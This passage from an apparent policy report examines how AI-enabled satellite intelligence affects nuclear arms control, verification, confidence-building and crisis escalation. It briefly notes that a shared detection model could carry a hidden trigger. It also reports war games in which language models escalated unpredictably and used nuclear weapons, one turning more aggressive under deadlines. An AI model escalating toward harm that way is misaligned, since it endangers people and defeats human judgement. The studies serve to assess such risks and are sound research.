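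Buying satellites only partly narrows the gap. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, describes the United Arab Emirates' five radar satellites, which can resolve details of 25 centimetres. They feed an AI system that, according to its operator, delivers usable intelligence within minutes. The US government cannot switch the satellites off, but the Emirates made them with a Finnish company, so replacements depend on European export rules.

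### Photographs for both sides in the Sinai

The best-documented attempts to share intelligence involve tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. On 7 August 1970, a US-brokered ceasefire between Israel and Egypt took effect along the Suez Canal. Neither side could build new military installations within 50 kilometres of the ceasefire line, and each was to monitor the other's compliance with its own aircraft and other means. The next day, Israel accused Egypt of moving anti-aircraft missiles forward and asked Washington to act.

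The United States could neither confirm nor deny the charge. The CIA's *The Arab-Israeli Ceasefire of 1970* (1973), a secret study that the agency later released, explains that nobody had an exact picture of the zone when the ceasefire began, so a newly discovered missile site might have been there all along. American U-2 aircraft took their first photographs against the light, and most were unreadable. Washington did not have firm enough evidence to protest to Cairo until 19 August, and then only about three minor violations. Egypt replied that its people had visited the coordinates and found nothing. It later argued that some sites were dummies and that crews had hidden the missiles in the zone before the ceasefire.

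By mid-October the number of missile sites in the zone had grown from 79 to 152. The study suggests that the delay may have encouraged this, since Egypt had good reason to think that Washington had seen the early violations and decided to ignore them. Egypt also rejected the American flights. JTA's *Cairo Balks at U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance of Cease-fire Zone* summarises a report in the newspaper Al Ahram, which pointed out that the ceasefire allowed only Israel and Egypt to watch each other.

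After the 1973 war, both countries accepted the same kind of flight. A 1974 *Memorandum of Understanding Between the U.S. Government and the Government of Israel* committed Washington to photographing the disengagement area every ten days to two weeks and giving the pictures to both countries. The *Interim Agreement between Israel and Egypt* (1975) raised the frequency to one flight every seven to ten days and added the United Nations as a recipient. Either party, or the UN force, could ask for an earlier flight. The agreement also set limits that an analyst could check by counting, including a maximum of eight battalions and 75 tanks in each side's restricted zone.

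Shared photographs did not prevent arguments about what they showed. Israel claimed that Egypt had at least six battalions too many, while UN observers, relying partly on American intelligence, put the excess at three and later at one. An Israeli newspaper accused the Americans of deliberately blurring the pictures. The American and Israeli governments eventually blamed cloud, and officers from both countries began to interpret the photographs together, as JTA's *U.S., Israel to Jointly Interpret Satellite Photographs of Sinai* reports. JTA mentions no Egyptian officers taking part, so Egypt still had to trust an interpretation that its rival had helped to make.

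*Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) credits monitoring with a significant supporting role in Egypt and Israel's six-year move from war to peace. Unlike in 1970, both sides had consented to the flights, both received the photographs, and the limits were clear. The pictures also covered a strip of desert, not the two countries' most important weapons.

Nuclear rivals would find this hard to copy. Egypt and Israel could both turn to a much stronger country that wanted the agreement to last. The United States, Russia and China have no such third party, because no other country has better satellites than they do.

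### Four schemes for nuclear powers

In 1978 France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency that would have checked compliance with arms agreements and watched crises on behalf of all countries. A UN group of experts judged the plan feasible. It suggested starting with a centre to interpret images donated by states, then adding ground stations, and only later launching the agency's own satellites. Neither superpower supported the idea. Between them they owned nearly all the reconnaissance satellites, so the first stage depended on them for images, and an agency with its own images could have contradicted them in public. Such an agency could now use commercial images instead of donated ones, but it could still publicly contradict states that have their own satellites.

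The United States and Russia came closer to sharing data on missile launches. Over the New Year of 2000, Russian and American officers sat together at a temporary centre in Colorado in case the date change caused false warnings. That June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent joint data exchange centre in Moscow. Each side would have passed on processed information about launches that its warning systems detected, revealing little about the sensors. The two governments argued over taxes and legal liability, relations then worsened, and the centre never opened. Sharing the data does not seem to have been the main difficulty, so a more modest scheme than France's could also fail.

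The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let more than 30 countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The host could inspect the aircraft and its cameras beforehand, its officers flew along, and the cameras could not show detail finer than 30 centimetres. Any member could get copies of the pictures, which mattered most to countries without satellites. This came close to what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, and members completed well over a thousand flights. But the United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and used pictures of American infrastructure to plan possible attacks. Russia left the following year. The host's checks on the cameras had not removed the suspicion that a rival would use permitted pictures for targeting.

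The most successful scheme belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Its planned network of 337 facilities monitors the ground, sea and air for shock waves and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles. A centre in Vienna receives the data and offers every member state both the raw recordings and its own analysis. Software produces a first list of events within hours, and human analysts then correct it. The centre also uses a statistical program, NET-VISA, to suggest events that the older software missed. The centre's staff describe each event but leave governments to decide whether it was a nuclear test. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, although the treaty has never entered into force.

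Seismic data is easier to share than satellite images because a seismometer in one country can record an explosion in another without showing where anyone keeps missiles. The network therefore verifies a ban while giving almost no help to an attacker. A shared system for monitoring launchers would be more difficult. Still, the treaty's division of labour could work for images: everyone gets the raw data, a common office does a first analysis, and each government may disagree with it.

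### What outsiders found in China

Commercial satellites have given people outside government some of what the French agency would have provided. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used the state television clip to find a Chinese training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, where crews were building new silos under the inflatable domes. In 2021 other researchers looked for the same domes elsewhere. Korda writes that within about a month they had identified three more fields with room for about 320 silos, more than twice as many as Russia operates. Korda found the one near Hami, in China's far west.

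US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, soon confirmed the discoveries. American intelligence had presumably seen the silos already, but because outsiders had published the evidence, the command could discuss the silos without exposing a secret source. Open-source research can ease the disclosure dilemma in this way. According to Korda, diplomats also find independent estimates useful because they can discuss them with foreign counterparts without revealing classified information.

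Such estimates can be very accurate. In 2010 Kristensen and Robert Norris calculated that the United States had 5,100 warheads. As they were about to publish, the government released the true figure, 5,113, for the first time. But they relied on many documents from an unusually open country, and there has been no similar chance to check estimates for China.

The silo discovery also shows what outsiders are likely to miss. The fields were huge and in open desert, and the domes looked like nothing else there. The images did not show which silos held missiles, or whether China meant to fill them all. Outsiders found the fields after a lucky clue, and it is hard to know how many less conspicuous sites they overlooked. Korda adds that analysts need years to learn what to look for, mostly teach themselves, and often can't afford the images. AI may reduce the labour, but it could also let an inexperienced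 person with a good detector publish a false discovery much faster.

Commercial monitoring is a partial substitute for a state's own satellites. It works well for large, fixed construction and badly for mobile launchers, warheads and anything indoors. It also depends on a few companies that governments can influence.

### When governments restrict the images

American satellite companies need a federal licence, which lets the government order them to withhold images for national security reasons. The industry calls this power shutter control, and CJR reports that Washington has never formally used it. Instead, at the start of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail. For many years a US law also prevented American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available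 from foreign suppliers, which made the nuclear site at Dimona harder for outsiders to study.

There is a military case for restrictions. In *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, Townsend (2021), a US Army officer, describes Iran's January 2020 missile attack on a base in Iraq used by American troops. The US company Planet released detailed pictures the same day. Iran could have used them to correct its aim before a second attack, but they also showed the public that the damage was limited, which helped calm the crisis. Townsend concludes that the same image can harm or help national security, depending on what happens next.

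A state that relies on another's intelligence can easily lose access to it, as Ukraine did in March 2025. When President Trump paused intelligence support, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency closed its portal of commercial satellite images to Ukrainian users, as Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reports. Maxar, the satellite company involved, said in its *Statement* (2025) that it had changed nothing for its direct customers and that Ukraine was not one of them. Access began to return on 12 March after talks between the US and Ukrainian governments, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025).

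The restrictions during the 2026 war on Iran were much wider. Planet held back new pictures of the region for four days from 6 March, and soon extended this to two weeks. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold images indefinitely because the US government had asked all suppliers to do so (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Vantor, formerly Maxar, also limited access but said this was its own policy. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company. *Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026) reported that Planet was restoring access by July, but in late November *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (Militarnyi, 2026) described the restoration as only partial.

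Journalists found substitutes for a while. Kelevitch describes how The Washington Post used 128 pictures published by Iranian state-linked media to count damage at 15 American military sites. Its reporters checked 109 of them against free images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites. Without an independent source, they would have had to trust pictures from one of the countries at war. Then, in July, the EU agreed to an American request to delay Sentinel images of part of the Sea of Oman by 24 hours. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* (2026) points out that the EU published neither the exact boundary of the affected area nor a date for ending or reviewing the delay.

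These cases mostly concerned conventional war, but Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, reports a warning that the restrictions also hamper outside monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme. The restrictions may not have stopped Iran from getting images. Militarnyi reports that Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, told The New York Times that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places. If so, the restrictions mainly affected people who would not or could not buy from those suppliers.

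A fixed delay would be a better compromise between security and verification than a blackout. Two weeks hardly matter to an analyst counting silos, but they make a picture of a mobile launcher useless to an attacker. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told CJR that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem in the war and that an indefinite one might not add anything. A delay does have a drawback in a fast crisis. Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that its main effect was to make quick findings less certain.

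### Designing a shared analysis service

Rivals could try to combine the test-ban network's approach with commercial images and AI. A joint service might photograph declared silo fields, bomber bases, submarine ports and launcher garrisons once a week. Covering 400 sites would take 20,800 images a year and cost about $6 million at the price used above. Getting rivals to accept the results would be much harder than funding the service.

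Members would first need common data. Every member should receive the original images after the same delay, with a signed record of their source. Suppliers should come from several countries so that no single government could cut off the images, and each member should keep its own copy of the archive. Members should also agree on a starting inventory, to avoid the problem of 1970, when nobody could prove what had been in the zone before.

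The members would also have to agree on a model. They could publish its weights and fix the version for a year, since a mid-year update might change the number of launchers it finds even if nothing had changed on the ground. Each government could then run the model on its own computers and confirm that it got the same answer. The published model could still contain a hidden trigger, as could the networks proposed for warhead inspection, so each government should also run its own private model on the same images.

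Auditors would test the shared model on images whose contents only they knew, and publish its error rates separately for each kind of site. They would also check a random sample of the images in which the model had found nothing. One analyst reading 20 a day could cover about a quarter of the year's images. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the service would raise about 208 false alarms a year, or four a week. Sending them all to rival governments as suspected violations would do more harm than good, so a mixed team of analysts should examine them first.

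A state under suspicion would need a right of appeal. It should see the image, the model's output and the analysts' reasons, and have a fixed time to reply. It could ask for a radar image, give an innocent explanation, or offer to uncover the object during a satellite pass. If the analysts still disagreed, the service should publish both views. The service should report that two objects under nets resemble launchers and let governments decide whether there was a violation, as the centre in Vienna does with explosions.

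The powerful states have reason to refuse, because they already have better images and the service would help others check on them. But they would gain evidence they could use in public without exposing their own satellites. Such evidence might have helped the United States a good deal during the INF dispute, though the banned missile was small and mobile and a weekly photograph might well have missed it.

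Targeting is a more serious objection. Anyone can already buy pictures of a launcher garrison, but a complete, checked list, updated weekly, would save an attacker a lot of work. A delay protects mobile launchers but not garrisons or silos. States with small forces would bear most of this risk and might accept coverage only of sites that are already public knowledge.

A cheating state could also test its camouflage against the published model, though not against the private ones. Members might still trust the shared model too much. If it detected nothing for five years, a state hiding launchers indoors could cite that as evidence of compliance. The service would therefore have to list what it could not detect alongside what it had found.

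The shared data would be more valuable than the shared model. Israel and Egypt had the same photographs but no agreed method of interpreting them, and the test-ban network would still be useful if every government did its own analysis. Rivals who could not agree on software could start with a shared archive of images of silo fields, whose locations are already public, and compare their separate counts.

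## Confidence-building and reassurance when intelligence is fast

On 15 February 2022, Russia announced that some of its troops near Ukraine were returning to their bases. Western governments compared the claim with satellite images and other intelligence, and the next day a US official said that Russia had added about 7,000 troops. Russia invaded on 24 February. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) depend on the same comparison, because a state's statement about what it is doing reassures a rival only if it matches what the rival observes. Faster intelligence should make honest statements more useful and false ones riskier, but only if the analysis is right.

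### An announced missile test

Suppose Russia notifies the United States on Monday, under their 1988 agreement, that it will fire an intercontinental missile on Wednesday from Plesetsk, in the north-west, at a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. The United States needs to check whether the launch matches the notice and whether anything unusual is happening elsewhere, since a test would be good cover for preparing an attack.

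Matching the launch to the notice is quick and requires little AI. Infrared satellites detect the exhaust within about a minute. The engines burn out a few minutes later, and computers can then predict where the missile will land. If the predicted landing point is in Kamchatka, the launch fits the notice.

Checking whether launchers have left their garrisons at other bases takes longer than checking Plesetsk. Without software, analysts might start with Plesetsk and not finish going through images of the other bases until Thursday, after the test was over. With software, they could have a first answer within hours of the notice. If two garrisons looked emptier than usual, American officials would have a day or more to ask Moscow why.

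The same software will also raise false alerts. If it reads three images a day from each of 60 bases, it will read 360 between Monday and Wednesday. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, it will produce 3.6 false alerts on average, and the chance of none is 0.99³⁶⁰, or less than 3%. An honest test will therefore almost always coincide with at least one false alert. Russia could help by listing other units that will move that week, but it may prefer to keep those movements secret.

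A launch notice can also fail because it never reaches the radar crews. Norway told Russia weeks in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but nobody passed the message to the Russian crews. They saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. A database of notices linked to the radar would have solved the problem without AI. Such a link should only help crews decide what to check. If it automatically cleared every launch that matched a notice, an attacker could announce a test and fire a real weapon.

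### How fast intelligence can calm a crisis

Russia would probably have to move warheads out of storage before using a short-range nuclear weapon. During the war in Ukraine, American officials repeatedly said they had seen no sign of preparations to use one. How reassuring that is depends on how likely they were to see such preparations.

Suppose a government in a crisis thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is moving warheads. Its intelligence would detect a real movement 60% of the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time. If it reports nothing, the chance falls to about 10%. With a 90% detection rate, the chance would fall below 3%.

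An agency that fears missing a movement may lower its alert threshold. Suppose this raises the detection rate to 90% but the false alarm rate to 30%. The absence of an alert is still reassuring, because it leaves only about a 3% chance of a movement. But the chance of an alert is now 42%, and more than half of alerts would be false.

Even a 60% detection rate may be optimistic, because Morić and Korda doubt that satellites can regularly detect warhead convoys. They propose a halt to heavy traffic at warhead stores, which would help because satellites could check it much more easily than a promise that no warhead had moved.

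Outsiders can also compare threats with military activity. In *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, Withorne used free European satellite images to count Russian missile submarines at Gadzhiyevo, their home port in the Arctic. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, five of seven operational submarines were in port. Three days later, a radar image showed what were probably two submarines. On 24 October 2022, when Russia was accusing Ukraine of planning to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb", only one or two were in port. Russian threats increased again in March 2023, but three or four submarines stayed in port, as normal. Withorne concludes that the deployments made the 2022 threats more credible and that the lack of a deployment in 2023 helped discredit that year's threats.

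The counts are good evidence of what the submarines were doing, but weaker evidence of what Russia intended. If each of seven submarines is in port half the time, independently of the others, two or fewer will be there on 23% of days. The fall from five to two in three days is stronger evidence than either count. The October deployment coincided with a nuclear exercise, which may explain it. Sending submarines to sea also protects them from attack, so a government might do it out of fear. And Russia would have been more likely to use a short-range weapon in Ukraine than a submarine's long-range missiles, so seeing submarines in port could not rule out the danger people feared most.

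Withorne read these images without AI and mentions machine learning only as a future addition. Software could count the submarines every day for years instead of on a handful of dates, which would better show how unusual a given count is.

AI might also prevent some false warnings of attack. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes programs that could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or recognise a faulty sensor. In 2024 the US company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile.

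On 26 September 1983, a new, partly automated Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. Sunlight reflected from clouds into the satellites' sensors had probably caused the false alarm. Software that looked for sensor faults might have helped Petrov check the report, but it could also have missed a rare reflection absent from its training data. Petrov's reasoning about how an enemy would behave is an example of the wider context that Agahi warns AI may lack.

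### How it can make a crisis worse

Precautions can look like preparations for attack. Suppose one state's software raises a false alert, so the state sends its launchers into the forest. The rival's software notices, and the rival takes precautions of its own. If each alert leads to r further alerts on average, the total number, including the first, is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. If r is 0.5, one false alert leads to two in total and the scare fades. If r is 0.9 the total is ten, and if r is 1 or more the alerts may never stop. Better sensors can raise r, because each side sees more of the other's precautions. Faster analysis shortens each round. Ten rounds that last a day each give diplomats more than a week to step in, but ten rounds of an hour each could be over by morning. A government can lower r by explaining its precautions before the rival's software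 flags them.

Experts disagree about whether AI gives leaders more or less time to decide. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that faster processing could give leaders more time to respond to an attack. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026) warns that warfare with AI will leave less time for human judgement. Both could be right, because a state gains time when its own analysis speeds up and loses time when its rival can plan and strike faster. If software cuts ten minutes of checking to two, leaders gain eight minutes to think, unless the armed forces use those minutes to launch earlier.

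Some states may already plan to launch before an attack lands. The United States has that option and believes China may be moving toward it. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, as saying that China can retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons arrive. Su and colleagues find no direct link so far between AI and these plans, but such plans leave little time to correct a mistaken warning.

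Neighbours have even less time. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time to make useful contact through a hotline. Faster software would have helped little, because a missile's flight path does not show whether its warhead is nuclear.

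Predictions of a rival's intentions are especially risky because satellites cannot observe intentions. In the early 1980s, the KGB ran a programme called RYAN to warn of a Western nuclear attack. Officers abroad looked for signs such as lights burning late in government offices, and a computer model compared Soviet and American strength using some 40,000 weighted items. Because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, some officers sent in ones they did not believe, and these added to Moscow's fears. A modern model could process far more information, but it would still have very few nuclear crises to learn from.

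Knowing a launcher's precise location can also create pressure to attack, because the information goes out of date within minutes. A leader who learns that all of a rival's launchers are briefly in view may feel that waiting means giving up the chance to destroy them. The pressure is strongest when the attacker has weapons close enough to reach the launchers within minutes.

### What war games and experiments have found

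Most published war games on AI and nuclear escalation test language models in the role of leaders or advisers. In one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. One model was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when there was a deadline.

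The effect of the deadline is worrying because crises often involve deadlines. But no government is known to be planning to let a language model make such decisions, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game. These results provide little evidence about what happens when human leaders receive AI-enabled intelligence.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran an experiment closer to an analyst's work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft, then let them change their answers after receiving advice, sometimes from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the excessive trust levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that brief training could be worse than none. But the participants were members of the public facing no real danger, and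 nobody seems to have published an experiment in which officials handle the same nuclear crisis with and without machine-read intelligence.

### Can a state promise not to use what it knows?

The hardest fear to calm is that a rival will use its intelligence to destroy a state's second-strike force. The rival could promise not to, much as Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1994 to stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries. Clinton and President Jiang Zemin of China made a similar agreement in 1998. No one could check these promises, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. A promise about the use of intelligence would be at least as hard to check, since the first clear sign of a breach might be the attack itself.

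States can make more convincing promises about things a rival can observe. The main proposals concern submarines, satellites and sensors.

Two states could agree not to follow each other's missile submarines, or could mark out patrol areas that the other side's anti-submarine forces would avoid. Such a promise would matter even in a conventional war. In the 1980s the US Navy openly planned to attack Soviet missile submarines early in a war, before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

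A state could detect some breaches. Satellites can see a surface ship towing microphones, and divers or underwater drones might find sensors on the seabed. A quiet submarine is much harder to detect. American submarines collided with Russian ones near Russia's Arctic coast in 1992 and 1993, and Russia might never have known the American submarines were there without the collisions. A state would need the same skill in hunting submarines to police its own patrol area that its rival is supposed to give up.

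Analysis on land would leave no trace. Su and colleagues note that Australia, Britain and the United States have tested algorithms that process sonar data to help track Chinese submarines. China could not tell whether recordings from an ordinary naval patrol had gone through such software. A protected area would also show an attacker where to search if the promise were broken.

The United States has had little reason to accept limits, because it has been better at tracking submarines than its rivals. That could change. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and other advances could threaten American missile submarines too. For now, Su and colleagues suggest a more modest step: rules for safe conduct under water. These could draw on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and a 2014 code for naval encounters in the western Pacific, though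 both deal mainly with ships and aircraft that can see one another. New rules might require underwater drones to keep their distance from submarines. Both sides would at least know if a collision occurred.

Simon Cleobury and Maÿlis Mennesson, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, propose that the major powers pledge not to target satellites used for nuclear command. These satellites are few, and they detect missile launches and carry orders to nuclear forces.

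States could easily see that a satellite had been blown up, but would find it much harder to establish why one had gone silent. Jamming, a cyberattack and an ordinary fault can look alike at first. Cleobury and Mennesson accept that states could check compliance only with their national technical means. Governments would also have to agree on which satellites the pledge protected, and many do not publicly identify theirs because that would help an attacker. They could get around this by protecting every satellite in certain orbits, or by setting a minimum distance for approaching another country's satellites. Ground radars and telescopes could measure that distance, but could not detect an attempt to hack a satellite.

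China might object that the pledge would mostly benefit the United States, which has the largest network of such satellites. RSIS therefore suggests combining it with other measures, such as limits on testing anti-satellite weapons. The pledge would protect a state's ability to see an attack and order a reply, but it would not stop a rival from using its own satellites to find launchers.

States could limit the number of radar satellites that can follow vehicles. Other countries can track these satellites and calculate how often they pass over a base. They can also detect the satellites' radar signals, so a state could tell when one was examining its territory. In principle, a limit could allow enough passes to count launchers but too few to track them.

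It is probably too late for such a limit. Commercial companies already operate many radar satellites, and a state could buy images from them or get images from an ally. It is also impossible to see from the ground what software a satellite carries. Su and colleagues mention a Chinese radar satellite, reportedly fitted with AI processors for identifying targets quickly, that photographed the US naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. An American observer could calculate when the satellite passed overhead but could not tell whether it was counting ships or following one of them.

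Limits on weapons may offer better reassurance than limits on intelligence, because a rival can count warheads, at least roughly, but cannot check what the attacker's analysts know. A cap on warheads also restricts how many mobile launchers an attacker can target. If the attacker needs 45 warheads to be sure of hitting one launcher that has been moving for half an hour, the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed would cover only 34 launchers, with almost none left for silos or other targets. A cap works less well as tracking improves, because the attacker then needs fewer warheads for each launcher. It would also have to include accurate non-nuclear missiles, which could destroy launchers in the open.

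### What states have promised about AI

States have found it easier to promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons than to make promises about warning software. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but they made no such promise about the software.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had gone further in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could include intelligence analysis and early warning. According to Su and colleagues, however, states have not yet specified which actions must stay in human hands.

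| Statement | States | What people must control | Does it cover intelligence and warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty paper, 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | **Apparently**, but it does not define those actions |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, September 2024 | Many states, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States | Nuclear decision-making | **Apparently**, in similar words |
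| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | China, United States | The start of major military action, by the US account | Not mentioned |

Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons when Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025. The commander of Russia's land-based missile forces had said in 2024 that replacing a human in that decision was "currently impractical", which does not rule it out later. The UN General Assembly took up the principle of human control in a resolution that Mexico proposed in November 2025. Even so, Perry World House points out that governments have not formally committed to renouncing launch decisions by AI.

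Some non-nuclear states dislike the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. When the United States sought support for a 2023 declaration on military AI, it left out a sentence on this principle. Officials from these states had worried that the sentence might seem to approve of nuclear use as long as a human gave the order.

Trump and Xi reached the latest understanding at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more kinds of operation than the 2024 statement, but Bessent mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor warning systems. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed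 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

No outsider could detect a breach of any of these promises. An inspector would have to sit in a nuclear command centre during a crisis, and might still be unable to tell whether an officer was judging a recommendation or merely approving it. States may keep the promises anyway, because leaders do not want to lose control of their own weapons. But this also means the promises rule out something few people expected a government to do, so they reassure a rival only a little.

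A commitment about warning would address a more likely danger. For instance, states could promise never to treat an attack as confirmed on the basis of one sensor or one program. The United States already says it would rely on several independent sensors. A rival could not verify compliance in a crisis, but published procedures and exercises would provide some evidence of it. Armed forces that train to a rule are also more likely to follow it.

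### Incident notices and shared tests

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as well, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), so it is unclear whether a fault in warning software would qualify.

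Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement, and suggests judging them as confidence-building measures. A message should then be judged by whether its receiver could check it. Suppose an American program that defends military networks breaks into a Chinese nuclear command system, and Washington reports that this was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so Beijing would want to see the program's records, but these could reveal secret American methods. The best available check would be on American behaviour. If Washington says that the intrusion will end within ten minutes, and it does, Beijing has some reason to believe that Washington is in control and wants to stop.

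AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals from two experts in a long-running US-China dialogue. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a ban on autonomous attacks against those systems, a shared definition of human control, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

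A hotline is useful only if someone answers. Chinese officials refused American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An AI incident might need an answer in minutes. The two governments could agree in advance on a few standard messages that duty officers may send without waiting for their leaders, such as "we have detected a fault and are investigating". They could also practise sending them every week, so that an unanswered message would be informative.

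Shared testing standards are at an earlier stage. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states agree on principles for testing AI and common ways to assess its risks. Arms Control Today calls for technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks on AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Perry World House notes that many testing practices come from commercial companies and are already partly public, so governments could refer to them without describing secret programmes. It also argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough that an agreement could stay relevant for years.

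Nuclear rivals could agree on a shared set of tests for warning software, which each side would run on its own secret system, keeping the results to itself. The tests could simulate past false alarms, such as the sunlight reflections that a Soviet warning system mistook for missile launches in 1983 and the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. Neither side could verify that the other had passed, and neither would want to publish its failures, because an attacker could learn from them how to cause a false alarm or hide a real launch. But each side would benefit if the other fixed its faults, since a false alarm in one country could lead to attacks on both.

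## When there are more than two nuclear powers

New START, which expired in February 2026, limited two states, and each had only the other to check. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two states form 1 pair, three form 3, five form 10 and nine form 36.

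An additional rival can complicate an existing agreement between two nuclear powers, because whatever a state builds against one rival, or shows to it, also affects its other rival. Not every pair of nuclear powers is hostile, however. Britain and France, for example, have no wish to inspect each other's submarines.

### Why three states cannot all match the other two

Let a, b and c be the number of weapons that each of three states has. Suppose each demands at least as many as the other two combined:

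a ≥ b + c,  b ≥ a + c,  c ≥ a + b

Three nuclear powers cannot each have at least as many warheads as the other two combined. If their arsenals are a, b and c, adding the three requirements gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which no positive numbers satisfy. The Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*, by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, applies the problem to New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. If the United States, Russia and China each had 1,550, the United States might want 3,100 to match the other two. Russia would then need 4,650 to match the United States and China, and China would need 7,750 to match the United States and Russia.

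A state could settle for less than parity. If each of n states wants at least k times the combined force of all the others, the same addition shows that they can all have it only if k is at most 1/(n − 1).

| Number of states | Pairs | Largest share of the others' combined force that every state can have at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.5% |

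Equal limits for three states leave each with half of what the other two have together. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* argues that Washington cannot accept this while Russia and China are aligned. Moscow and Beijing, in turn, would not accept limits that kept their combined total below the American one. Whether half is enough depends on whether the other two would ever fight on the same side, and analysts cannot learn that from satellites.

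A state could instead aim only to have enough weapons survive an attack. Krepinevich assumes that a force of 1,550 weapons would have 400 left after an attack, enough to deter one rival. Deterring two rivals would take 800 surviving weapons, which would require a force of 3,100 if the same share survived. All three states can meet this goal at once, which is not true of parity, but only if their weapons stay hard to find. If better tracking halved the share that survived, each state would need 6,200. AI-enabled intelligence could therefore drive an arms race even among states that had given up on parity.

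A third state can also make a crisis spread, because each alert can now set off others in two rivals. If each alert causes an average of 0.4 further alerts in each rival, the earlier formula gives a total of five alerts, compared with about 1.7 with only one rival. At 0.5 per rival, alerts among three states might never stop, although they would fade between two. These figures are an upper estimate when two of the states are friendly, since Russia, for example, might ignore Chinese precautions that alarm Washington.

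### How one rival's reassurance reaches another

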